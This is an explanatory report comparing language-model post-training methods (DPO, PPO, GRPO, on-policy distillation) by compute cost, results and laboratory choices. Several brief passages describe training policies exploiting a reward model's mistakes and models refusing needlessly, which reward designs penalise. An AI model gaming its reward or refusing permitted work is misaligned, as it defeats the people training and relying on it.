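Preparing preference data for agents that use tools can take substantial work. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes a research agent that avoids online interaction during preference training, so the trainer doesn't have to wait for web searches. Before this training, the fine-tuned model makes several attempts at each task, and a language model scores them for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. The developers pair each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gives four pairs per task, and discard pairs with tied scores. They collected about 21,000 pairs, which requires at least 5,250 tasks.

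### The early comparisons

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did at least as well as PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Three studies in 2024 found that online training had an advantage, but each measured something different.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found the largest differences on programming problems. The table gives their results for a 34-billion-parameter model. The model had five attempts at each APPS problem. It wrote 1,000 programs for each CodeContests problem, and public tests narrowed these to ten.

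| Training | APPS, introductory problems | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| Then DPO | – | 0.0% |
| Then repeated DPO | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| Then PPO | 44.4% | 22.4% |

The DPO model wrote meaningless code, and its fall from 15.2 percent to zero looks more like a training collapse than a measure of what offline learning can achieve. Its preference pairs also came from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, not from the model itself, so this is a particularly hard test of offline data.

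PPO outperformed repeated DPO only after careful tuning. With a batch size of 64, it solved only 18.0 percent of the introductory APPS problems, fewer than repeated DPO and far fewer than the model it started from. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1 percent. Larger batches then brought it to 42.3 percent, and a gradually updated reference model to 44.4 percent.

Xu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give safe answers. DPO on the existing data produced safe answers 55.4 percent of the time. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers before DPO raised this to 71.8 percent, because the model's own answers then resembled those in the dataset more closely. Repeated DPO on fresh answers labeled by a reward model reached 99.9 percent, about the same as PPO, but its answers were much less helpful.

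*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on the same labelled pairs. DPO trained on the pairs directly, while PPO used them to train a reward model. Across five datasets of up to 60,908 pairs, 13-billion-parameter models trained with PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher over 11 benchmarks than those trained with DPO. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point advantage in safety came almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, while its coding advantage appeared in all five.

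The choice of data mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets, and PPO reached 62.2 on the best one. Both methods used the same labels, but PPO used more compute because it also had to train a reward model and a critic and generate new answers.

### Separating fresh data from the loss

PPO and DPO differ in both their data and their loss. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the same pairwise loss, a relative of DPO's, for both online and offline training. The offline policy learned from a fixed set of pairs, while the online policy learned from its own answers, compared by a preference model trained on that fixed set. The final evaluation used a larger model in place of human judges.

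With policies of 770 million parameters, online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets. It also generally performed better when the two policies had moved equally far from the starting model. The study used this distance as its measure of budget, so the result does not show which method is better for a given number of GPU-hours.

Tang and colleagues then saved every answer pair from an online run and used them for offline training. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run. Shuffling them slightly did no harm, but fully randomizing the order left little improvement over ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena. So with this loss, the policy benefits from training on answers while it is still likely to generate them, not merely from a more varied dataset.

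Better answers alone were not enough either, since training on pairs written by the final, much stronger online policy still produced a weak offline policy. Including at least one answer from the starting model in each pair helped more. The offline policies became good at telling better answers from worse ones, but they also became less likely to write the better answers, as in the worked example.

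The results changed when Tang and colleagues used a different loss, plain supervised training on the better of two answers, which is a simple form of rejection sampling. Online training still did better on two of three datasets, but with this loss, training on shuffled answers from an online run did about as well as the run itself. Using the shuffled answers saves no compute, because the online run has to happen first.

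Larger policies narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly, in tests with up to 11 billion parameters.

### Repeating DPO with new answers

Repeated DPO brings the data closer to the current policy. The model writes a set of answers, a scorer ranks them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The generator then loads the new weights and the cycle repeats. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, places such methods between offline preference training and full reinforcement learning and notes that they are still limited by what the model produces.

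The clearest test on a more recent model is Meta's *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which started from Llama 3.1 8B and varied the number of updates between weight transfers. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a reward model scored answers to ordinary user requests. The last two columns give scores on two instruction-following benchmarks, judged by GPT-4o.

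| Training | Updates between transfers | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | No transfers | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Repeated DPO | 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Repeated DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Repeated DPO | 5 | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The DPO rows use the same loss and scorer, so the differences between them show the effect of fresh data. Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on Math500 but only a quarter of its gain on AlpacaEval. The last two rows compare the losses on fresh data. DPO and GRPO scored within the margin of error of each other on Math500, and each scored higher on one of the instruction-following benchmarks.

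Fresh data therefore mattered far more than the choice between these two losses, but it could be slightly out of date. In mathematics, 100 updates between transfers worked as well as one. On Arena-Hard, ten updates between transfers lowered the score by about 7 points, and Lanchantin and colleagues found 100 too unstable for user requests.

Less frequent transfers also reduce the wait for stragglers. If the 38 GPUs in the running example generate ten batches together, the work takes about an hour, or 6 minutes per batch. A batch generated separately takes at least 11 minutes, because a single full-length rollout takes that long. The developer gets much of the benefit of asynchronous generation from a simpler program that alternates between two jobs.

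Training with repeated DPO sometimes diverged suddenly, and in mathematics the answers could become extremely short if the reference model stayed fixed. DPO also cannot form a preference pair when a checker gives every answer in a group the same score, so it wastes the same groups as GRPO.

These results compare final quality without holding GPU-hours equal. They come from one 8-billion-parameter model that produced ordinary answers rather than long chains of reasoning.

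The reward signal separately affects results, but a better one does not always help. Ivison and colleagues kept PPO and the prompts fixed and replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 53 to 58 percent, but the average over all benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8.

Offline DPO can still improve a model after supervised training. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) compares the two stages on logic problems whose solutions a program can check. At 4 billion parameters, both versions solved 7,213 problems, the DPO version alone solved another 25, and the supervised version alone solved another 8. DPO mainly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve. At 27 billion parameters, it raised the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 percentage points. The experiment had no online run, so it doesn't show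 how much more the models would have improved by training on answers generated during the run.

### Letting a teacher score every token

On-policy distillation keeps generation but replaces the reward with the probabilities of a stronger model, the teacher. The student, the policy being trained, generates an answer. The teacher processes that answer in a single pass and computes the probability it assigns to each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

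*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) gives the usual loss, known as the reverse KL divergence:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid c_t)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid c_t)}{\pi_T(v \mid c_t)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $c_t$ is the text before position $t$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The most common version scores only the token the student generated, using $\log\pi_T - \log\pi_\theta$. If the student assigns a token probability 0.4 and the teacher assigns it 0.8, the score is 0.69, so training makes the token more likely. If the teacher assigns it 0.04, the score is −2.30.

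In one step of the running example, GRPO gets 512 rewards and distillation gets up to 16.4 million token scores. Distillation can therefore show where an answer went wrong, and it doesn't need a checker, a critic or several attempts at the same prompt.

How much data the teacher sends depends on the version of the loss. With a vocabulary of 152,000 entries, sending every probability for each token at 4 bytes apiece would take about 10 TB per step, while sending one number per token takes 66 MB. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a scoring method that avoids the large transfers. In its first test, a student learned to reason more briefly without a task reward and performed as well as before.

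A distillation step takes about as much compute as a step of reinforcement learning. In the running example, with a teacher as large as the student, generation takes 3.8 GPU-hours, the teacher 0.7 and the update 2.2. The total is 6.7, the same as for GRPO with a reference model. A teacher four times as large would raise it to 8.9.

In measured runs, generation still takes the most time. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a step took 868 seconds on two B200 GPUs, mostly for generation. Running three frozen models instead of a single teacher added only 20 percent. Later steps can take less compute if the student learns to write concisely from its teacher, as *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) found with a related method. In agent training, however, *What and When to Distill* (2026) reports that teacher scoring uses GPUs less efficiently than plain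 GRPO.

Weight transfers and stale rollouts also remain. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2026) ask in *AsyncOPD* how old the student's answers can be, a question that also arises in asynchronous reinforcement learning.

### The tenfold saving and the cost of the teacher

Since each step takes no less compute, any saving must come from using fewer steps or rollouts. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) has the best-known figures. It compares the two methods starting from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, which had already been trained on a teacher model's written answers.

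| Training | AIME 2024 | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave a better result with a tenth of the GPU-hours. At the price used earlier, $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, distillation would cost $2,700 to $5,400 and reinforcement learning would cost $27,000 to $54,000. The difference of 3.3 percentage points in the third column equals one of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, so it is weak evidence that distillation taught the model to solve new kinds of problems.

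Thinking Machines Lab publicised the method in October 2025. *New Thinking Machines post* (Kellogg, 2025) relays the lab's comparison with chess, in which reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach and distillation is like having an instructor rate every move. *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* (McKay) reports 70 percent on AIME 2024 for 1,800 GPU-hours instead of 17,920. Those GPU-hour figures come from the Qwen3 report, so they don't independently confirm the tenfold reduction.

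Some reported ratios are larger. McKay's headline gives 30, and jianyuh (2026), in *On Policy Distillation*, cites a gain of 50 to 100 times over reinforcement learning from the same laboratory. Ratios this far apart cannot come from the same comparison, and a developer should check the baseline before applying any of them to another task. jianyuh also warns that the single-token loss can be brittle on long outputs.

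On-policy distillation does not always save compute. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026), it took about 16 hours on one H100, while reinforcement learning took about 14.

The 1,800 GPU-hours also exclude the teacher's training. Suppose a company trains a teacher for 100,000 GPU-hours, the amount DeepSeek-R1-Zero took, solely to distil it into 8-billion-parameter students. Each student saves 16,120 GPU-hours, so the company saves compute overall only once it has distilled seven students. If it wanted the large model anyway, the first student already saves compute.

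A teacher also limits what the student can learn. The loss is lowest when the student reproduces the teacher's probabilities, including its mistakes, so the method alone gives no reason to expect the student to surpass the teacher. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tries to overcome this limit by extrapolating the reward implied by the teacher. A developer without a stronger model to use as a teacher still needs another source of reward.

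### Distilling without the student's own answers

A developer with a teacher model could go further and have it write all the answers before training. The student then trains on a fixed dataset, with no generation or weight transfers during the run. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using both kinds of distillation for small models, which first learn basic reasoning from the teacher's answers and then train on their own answers.

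Few experiments have tested whether the second phase is worth the resources it uses. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, kept the teacher and training procedure fixed and varied only the source of the answers, the direction of the loss and the learning rate. Their main tests used 8-billion-parameter teachers and 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions.

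The best average accuracy was 72 percent when training on the student's answers and 73 percent when training on the teacher's. The direction of the KL loss made a larger difference. Reverse KL, which gives most weight to tokens the student gives high probability, produced results from 35 to 72 percent depending on the other settings. Forward KL, which gives most weight to tokens the teacher gives high probability, stayed between 71 and 73 percent across those settings. How much performance the students lost on other tasks depended largely on the learning rate, not the source of the answers.

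On-policy answers helped students solve harder versions of the arithmetic task, but this advantage did not reliably last through a later round of reinforcement learning. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 150 steps in the main tests, so fixed answers may work less well for larger models and for tasks with hundreds of tool calls, where a student's early mistakes can lead to situations the teacher's answers never cover.

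## What laboratories chose and how far cost explains it

Published training recipes moved from PPO to DPO in 2023, then back towards online reinforcement learning starting in late 2024. Cost alone cannot explain both moves, because the first made training much cheaper and the second made it far more expensive.

### From PPO to DPO

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the early pattern in March 2022. In Lambert's outline, OpenAI fine-tuned a model on human demonstrations, trained a reward model on human comparisons and then ran PPO against that reward model. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, gives 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for PPO. A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. At 20 percent of peak speed, as in the running example, the PPO stage would take about 7,300 hours on one H100, slightly more than the example's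 1,000 steps. OpenAI could not have chosen DPO to save compute, because DPO appeared more than a year later.

One of the first well-known models trained with DPO was Zephyr, from Hugging Face. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, emphasised that their approach took "only a few hours of training without any additional sampling". Their experiments with 7-billion-parameter models typically took 2 to 4 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. These figures leave out the work of producing the preference data, for which another team had already collected four answers to each of 64,000 prompts and had GPT-4 rate all of the roughly 256,000 answers. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. GPT-4 also graded the benchmark, which may have favoured a model trained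 on its ratings.

A month later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, applied Zephyr's preference dataset and settings to their Tülu 2 models. They chose DPO for "the simplicity of its implementation", but training the 70-billion-parameter version still took about seven days on 512 Google TPU cores.

Meta gave similar reasons for Llama 3 in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be "less stable and harder to scale" than supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO. It also reports that DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better. If DPO had both advantages, Meta's choice doesn't show which one mattered more.

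The GPU bill alone is unlikely to have deterred Meta from online RL. Scaling the running example up to Llama 3's 405 billion parameters gives about 76,000 GPU-hours for 1,000 steps. Pretraining took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 27 million H100-hours at 40 percent of peak speed, so the online run would have added roughly 0.3 percent. The engineering was more daunting, since PPO with four models of this size needs 14.6 TB for weights and training state, or at least 183 GPUs with 80 GB each, before any KV cache. Meta also ran several rounds of fine-tuning and DPO instead of relying on a single fixed dataset, which is closer to repeated DPO than to the Zephyr recipe.

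### The return to online training

*Tulu 3*, published in November 2024, kept supervised fine-tuning and DPO but added online reinforcement learning as a last stage. The model earned a reward only when its answer to a task, such as a maths problem, proved correct. This stage brought back generation during training, but not the reward model used in traditional RLHF.

DeepSeek-R1 made online training central in January 2025. DeepSeek used R1-Zero to give the full model, R1, its initial reasoning behaviour. According to Lambert's outline, R1 then went through fine-tuning on reasoning, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning on selected answers and a final round of reinforcement learning. Training R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, at least 1,500 times as many as a Zephyr experiment, but R1-Zero is a far larger model.

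Other companies followed. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes a Scale AI manager who said that reinforcement learning was involved in more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier, and that it "requires much more compute" than earlier kinds of training. Scale AI sells services for this work and benefits from the trend, but laboratories have also shifted compute towards post-training, which is evidence of the same trend.

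### Training specialists and merging them

Many of the 2026 recipes train several specialist models and combine them. Microsoft AI trained its science, coding and safety models separately for an organisational reason, "to enable parallel development". The separation seems to have harmed the science model little, because Microsoft AI found that practice with tools neither helped nor harmed single-turn scientific reasoning. Science problems helped the coding model, so Microsoft AI included them in both the science and coding runs.

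Xiaomi popularised a different way of merging specialist models. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduces multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the specialist for that subject scores each token of the answer. Xiaomi chose this over averaging the specialists' weights or training the student on a fixed set of their answers.

Later systems differ in how many specialists they use and what information each one provides. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) covers DeepSeek-V4, while *Motif 3* (2026), *Micius-Flash* (2026) and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describe their own models.

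| Model | Specialists | What the merged model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 3 | Specialists' written answers, then brief reinforcement learning |
| Micius-Flash | 4 | Probabilities of the specialist's 32 most likely tokens |
| Motif 3 | 7 | Specialist's probability for each token the student wrote |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than 10 | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |
| Solar Open 2 | 12 | Probabilities for the whole vocabulary |

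In the running example, sending 32 tokens with their probabilities for each position takes about 4.2 GB per step at 8 bytes per entry. This is far more than sending one number per position, but far less than sending probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Adding specialists does not increase the scoring work, because each answer goes to only one of them, but it does take more memory. Solar's specialists have 250 billion parameters each, so twelve copies at 2 bytes per parameter take 6 TB. The developers keep them all in host memory and load one at a time onto the GPUs.

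Training separate specialist models probably makes the engineering easier, since each team can work at its own pace and a collapse in one run does not affect the others. It does not obviously save compute, because the reinforcement learning still has to cover every subject and merging the models adds another stage.

Online merging may also be an avoidable expense. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that carefully tuned training on fixed answers matched multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and that averaging weights recovered most of the gains. In its own experiments with models that handle images and text, averaging closed 67 percent of the gap between the base model and the specialists, but it also cites a test on text specialists in which simple averaging closed less than half of it.

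### Where the cost explanation works

Cost is a good explanation for the spread of DPO among smaller teams. A team with 16 GPUs and a public dataset could train a competitive chat model in an afternoon, without a generator, a reward model or a critic. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) rates DPO about as complex to implement as supervised fine-tuning, though limited by its preference data. The evidence on quality available by mid-2024 gave these teams little reason to switch. In the comparison on equal preference data described earlier, PPO's average advantage over DPO was only 0.7 points.

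Dropping the critic, which developers could do without, is also consistent with a aim of saving compute. In the running example, a critic as large as the policy would add about 2.9 GPU-hours to a 6-hour step and take up memory. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) concludes that GRPO removes this work but keeps PPO's main bottleneck, generation.

DeepSeek dropped the critic partly because of its compute cost and partly because it considered the critic awkward to train. Some teams still train critics on small budgets. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) uses PPO with a full critic for a 4-billion-parameter agent on eight GPUs. The much larger GLM-5.2 also needed a critic for its single-rollout training.

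### Where it fails

A laboratory that wanted only to minimise cost would have stayed with DPO after 2024 or distilled a stronger model. Microsoft AI chose not to distil other companies' models, on the principle that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited", and this clearly raised its costs. It accepts that distillation is faster but argues that the resulting models lack the steerability and robustness needed for long reinforcement learning runs. Its report gives no controlled comparison to support that claim.

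A better explanation is that laboratories weigh the cost against the expected gain, which verifiable rewards increased. In the Qwen3 comparison, reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score by 12.6 percentage points. That can't be compared directly with PPO's 0.7-point average advantage on other benchmarks, but the larger improvement makes an expensive system easier to justify.

Distillation improved the Qwen3 model more than reinforcement learning did, with a tenth of the GPU-hours, but it needed a stronger teacher. This requirement also explains why developers choose different methods. Companies training the strongest models have no such teacher and must get new capabilities another way, while those training smaller models can distill from a larger model, their own or another company's, instead of doing the compute-intensive exploration on the smaller one.

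*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple form of rejection sampling was competitive with GRPO and PPO, so the gains don't prove that a complex algorithm was necessary. Rejection sampling simplifies the update, but it still requires generating and checking answers, which is the main expense. The result suggests that a reliable reward on the model's own answers matters more than the exact loss function.

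Reward quality also helps explain the timing. Additional compute is more useful when the reward remains reliable, but the longer a policy trains, the more chances it has to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Microsoft AI found that programmed checks were less prone to this exploitation and held up better when the model trained on the same prompts repeatedly.

### Stability, tools and imitation

Stability is hard to separate from cost. Meta avoided algorithms it considered less stable, and an unstable run wastes GPU time and the time of the people who have to fix it. But a developer with unlimited GPUs would still prefer a method that works the first time, so stability is partly a separate reason to choose an algorithm.

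Available software matters too, especially for small teams. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* traces 1,598 papers that proposed general reinforcement learning methods for language models between January 2025 and June 2026. Only 37 of these methods were added to any of seven open training frameworks. One of them, GSPO, was in five frameworks within a week of publication. Of the 43 other papers that proposed such methods in the same month, only two had their methods added.

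The methods that frameworks adopted were often small changes to existing code. Among papers from 2025, 29 percent of the adopted methods changed a coefficient, limit, mask or weight in the loss, compared with 9 percent of a sample of the others. A new training stage or model was part of 26 percent of the adopted methods and 53 percent of the sample. The same share of both groups, 44 percent, had released code. These are associations, and the adopted methods may have been better, but the pattern is what one would expect if engineering effort limits what people use.

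The choices of the largest laboratories are harder to explain by the tools available. Microsoft AI, for example, built its own framework when the open ones didn't meet its needs. It still started from GRPO and adopted DAPO's change to how the loss averages over tokens. Of the 13 methods that the most frameworks include, 8 appear in the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters.

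Teams copy settings from earlier projects. Tülu 2 used Zephyr's settings even for a model ten times as large, and Lambert worked on both projects as well as Tülu 3. *PreciseCoder* (2026), which trains models to debug programs, uses clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28, the same as DAPO. Copying also saves money on preliminary experiments, but a team may keep a method long after the original reason for choosing it has stopped applying.

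### Training for helpfulness and safety

Microsoft AI combines several imperfect signals when it trains its helpfulness and safety specialist model, because nobody can write a test for tact or harmlessness that is as reliable as a program that checks mathematical answers.

- A reward model, trained only on human comparisons, scores general quality.
- Language-model judges assess particular aspects such as style, factual accuracy and safety.
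- Programs check explicit requirements and penalise answers outside a suitable range of lengths, because the judges tend to reward longer ones.

For some prompts, Microsoft AI ranks these rewards by importance instead of adding them, and a less important reward counts only if every answer in the group ties on the more important one. If four answers score 1, 1, 0.5 and 1 for following instructions, the third receives a negative advantage however well it reads. If all four score 1, the reward model's quality scores determine their advantages.

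An unsafe answer receives the minimum reward described earlier, whatever its other qualities. The training prompts include harmful requests, some written by people and others generated by automated attacks, and borderline requests that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer. Judges assess whether each response complies with the safety policy, refuses or helps to the right extent, and has a suitable tone. Unnecessary refusals also lose reward, so the model can't do well by refusing everything.

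The reward for honesty follows similar reasoning. It is highest for a confident correct answer, lower for a hedged correct answer, neutral for declining to answer, and most negative for a confident wrong answer. Without these differences, a model could avoid mistakes by making no claims.

After merging the specialists, Microsoft AI runs a shorter round of reinforcement learning to improve safety and style and reduce unnecessary refusals. It keeps some mathematics and code in this round because reasoning slowly gets worse without them.

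DeepSeek-R1's final round of reinforcement learning also aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness, using reward models alongside rule-based checks. Solar's developers trained each specialist with verifiable rewards. Motif's developers turn rewards off during merging, so that stage can pass on safe behaviour only if the specialists' probabilities already reflect it. Tunstall and colleagues stated that they had not considered safety when training Zephyr. A low-cost method for training a helpful chatbot therefore does not necessarily make it safe.

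### What shared infrastructure saves

Microsoft AI's three specialists use the same training recipe and software, and only the prompts and rewards differ. A laboratory that has already built a generator, a weight transfer system and failure recovery for reasoning can also use them for alignment. In 2023, many laboratories would have had to build all of this for alignment alone.

The additional generation is probably small too. In the data that Microsoft AI used to merge its specialists, helpfulness and safety made up 33 percent of the examples but 2 percent of the tokens. Science and competitive programming made up 56 percent of the examples and 89 percent of the tokens, so their examples were on average about 26 times as long as those for helpfulness and safety. If the running example's rollouts were 26 times shorter, each would have about 1,200 tokens, and a step would take roughly 0.23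 GPU-hours instead of 6.

This estimate leaves out the judges, and the percentages describe fine-tuning data, not the rollouts of the specialist's own run. The human comparisons, written prompts and safety tests also cost as much as before. But for a laboratory that already trains reasoning models online, compute is now a weak reason to avoid online alignment training, and the quality of the rewards is likely to be the harder problem.

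### Who can still do this work

A small team without that infrastructure is in a different position. In November 2026, Lambert, executive director of Trillium Labs, argued that complete post-training at the frontier is "rapidly becoming less accessible due to resource requirements", and compared this to pretraining in early 2023. He thinks the problem can be solved, but only with a lot of funding and commitment.

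Small runs are nevertheless cheaper and easier than ever. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) describes training language agents with PPO in under a day on eight H100s, which is less than 192 GPU-hours, or under $600 at the rental prices used earlier. *PreciseCoder* reports training models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on four to eight GPUs. PocketRL runs on a single gaming card, open libraries provide the basic training loop, and hosted services such as Tinker manage the machines.

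These projects show that outsiders can do online reinforcement learning, but not that they can reproduce a frontier recipe. *PreciseCoder* generates 192 answers of up to 6,144 tokens each per step, for a total of at most 1.2 million tokens, compared with 16.4 million in the running example. Its developers repeated the smaller runs three times but ran the 27-billion-parameter model only once. Microsoft AI's largest job used about 117,000 GPU-hours per day, over 600 times the total for the eight-GPU run. A complete recipe also needs several specialists, thousands of environments and a way to merge the results. Hosted services reduce the engineering work but don't supply these.

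The distinction determines which alignment questions outsiders can answer. They can compare reward designs, test how a small model learns to exploit a judge, or measure whether DPO and online training produce different kinds of refusal. They have much more difficulty finding out whether safe behaviour persists through a long run of coding tasks with hundreds of tool calls, or how it changes when a laboratory merges a specialist safety model with others trained on far more text.

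Small-scale results may also have less influence on practice. In the framework study, 41 percent of the papers from 2025 whose methods were included in the frameworks had trained a model with at least 30 billion parameters, compared with 10 percent of the sampled papers whose methods were not included. The gap remained after excluding papers from the companies that maintain the frameworks. Large tests are sometimes necessary because early results can favour the worse method, as the ScaleRL experiments showed, but requiring such tests puts researchers without large clusters at a disadvantage.

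Outsiders also have few public accounts of training failures to learn from. Of 7,075 discussions opened in the seven frameworks since January 2025, only 48 reported one. Published checkpoints can fill part of the gap. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* announces plans to release its software, specialists and merged model, which would let other researchers study the effects of merging without paying to train the specialists first.
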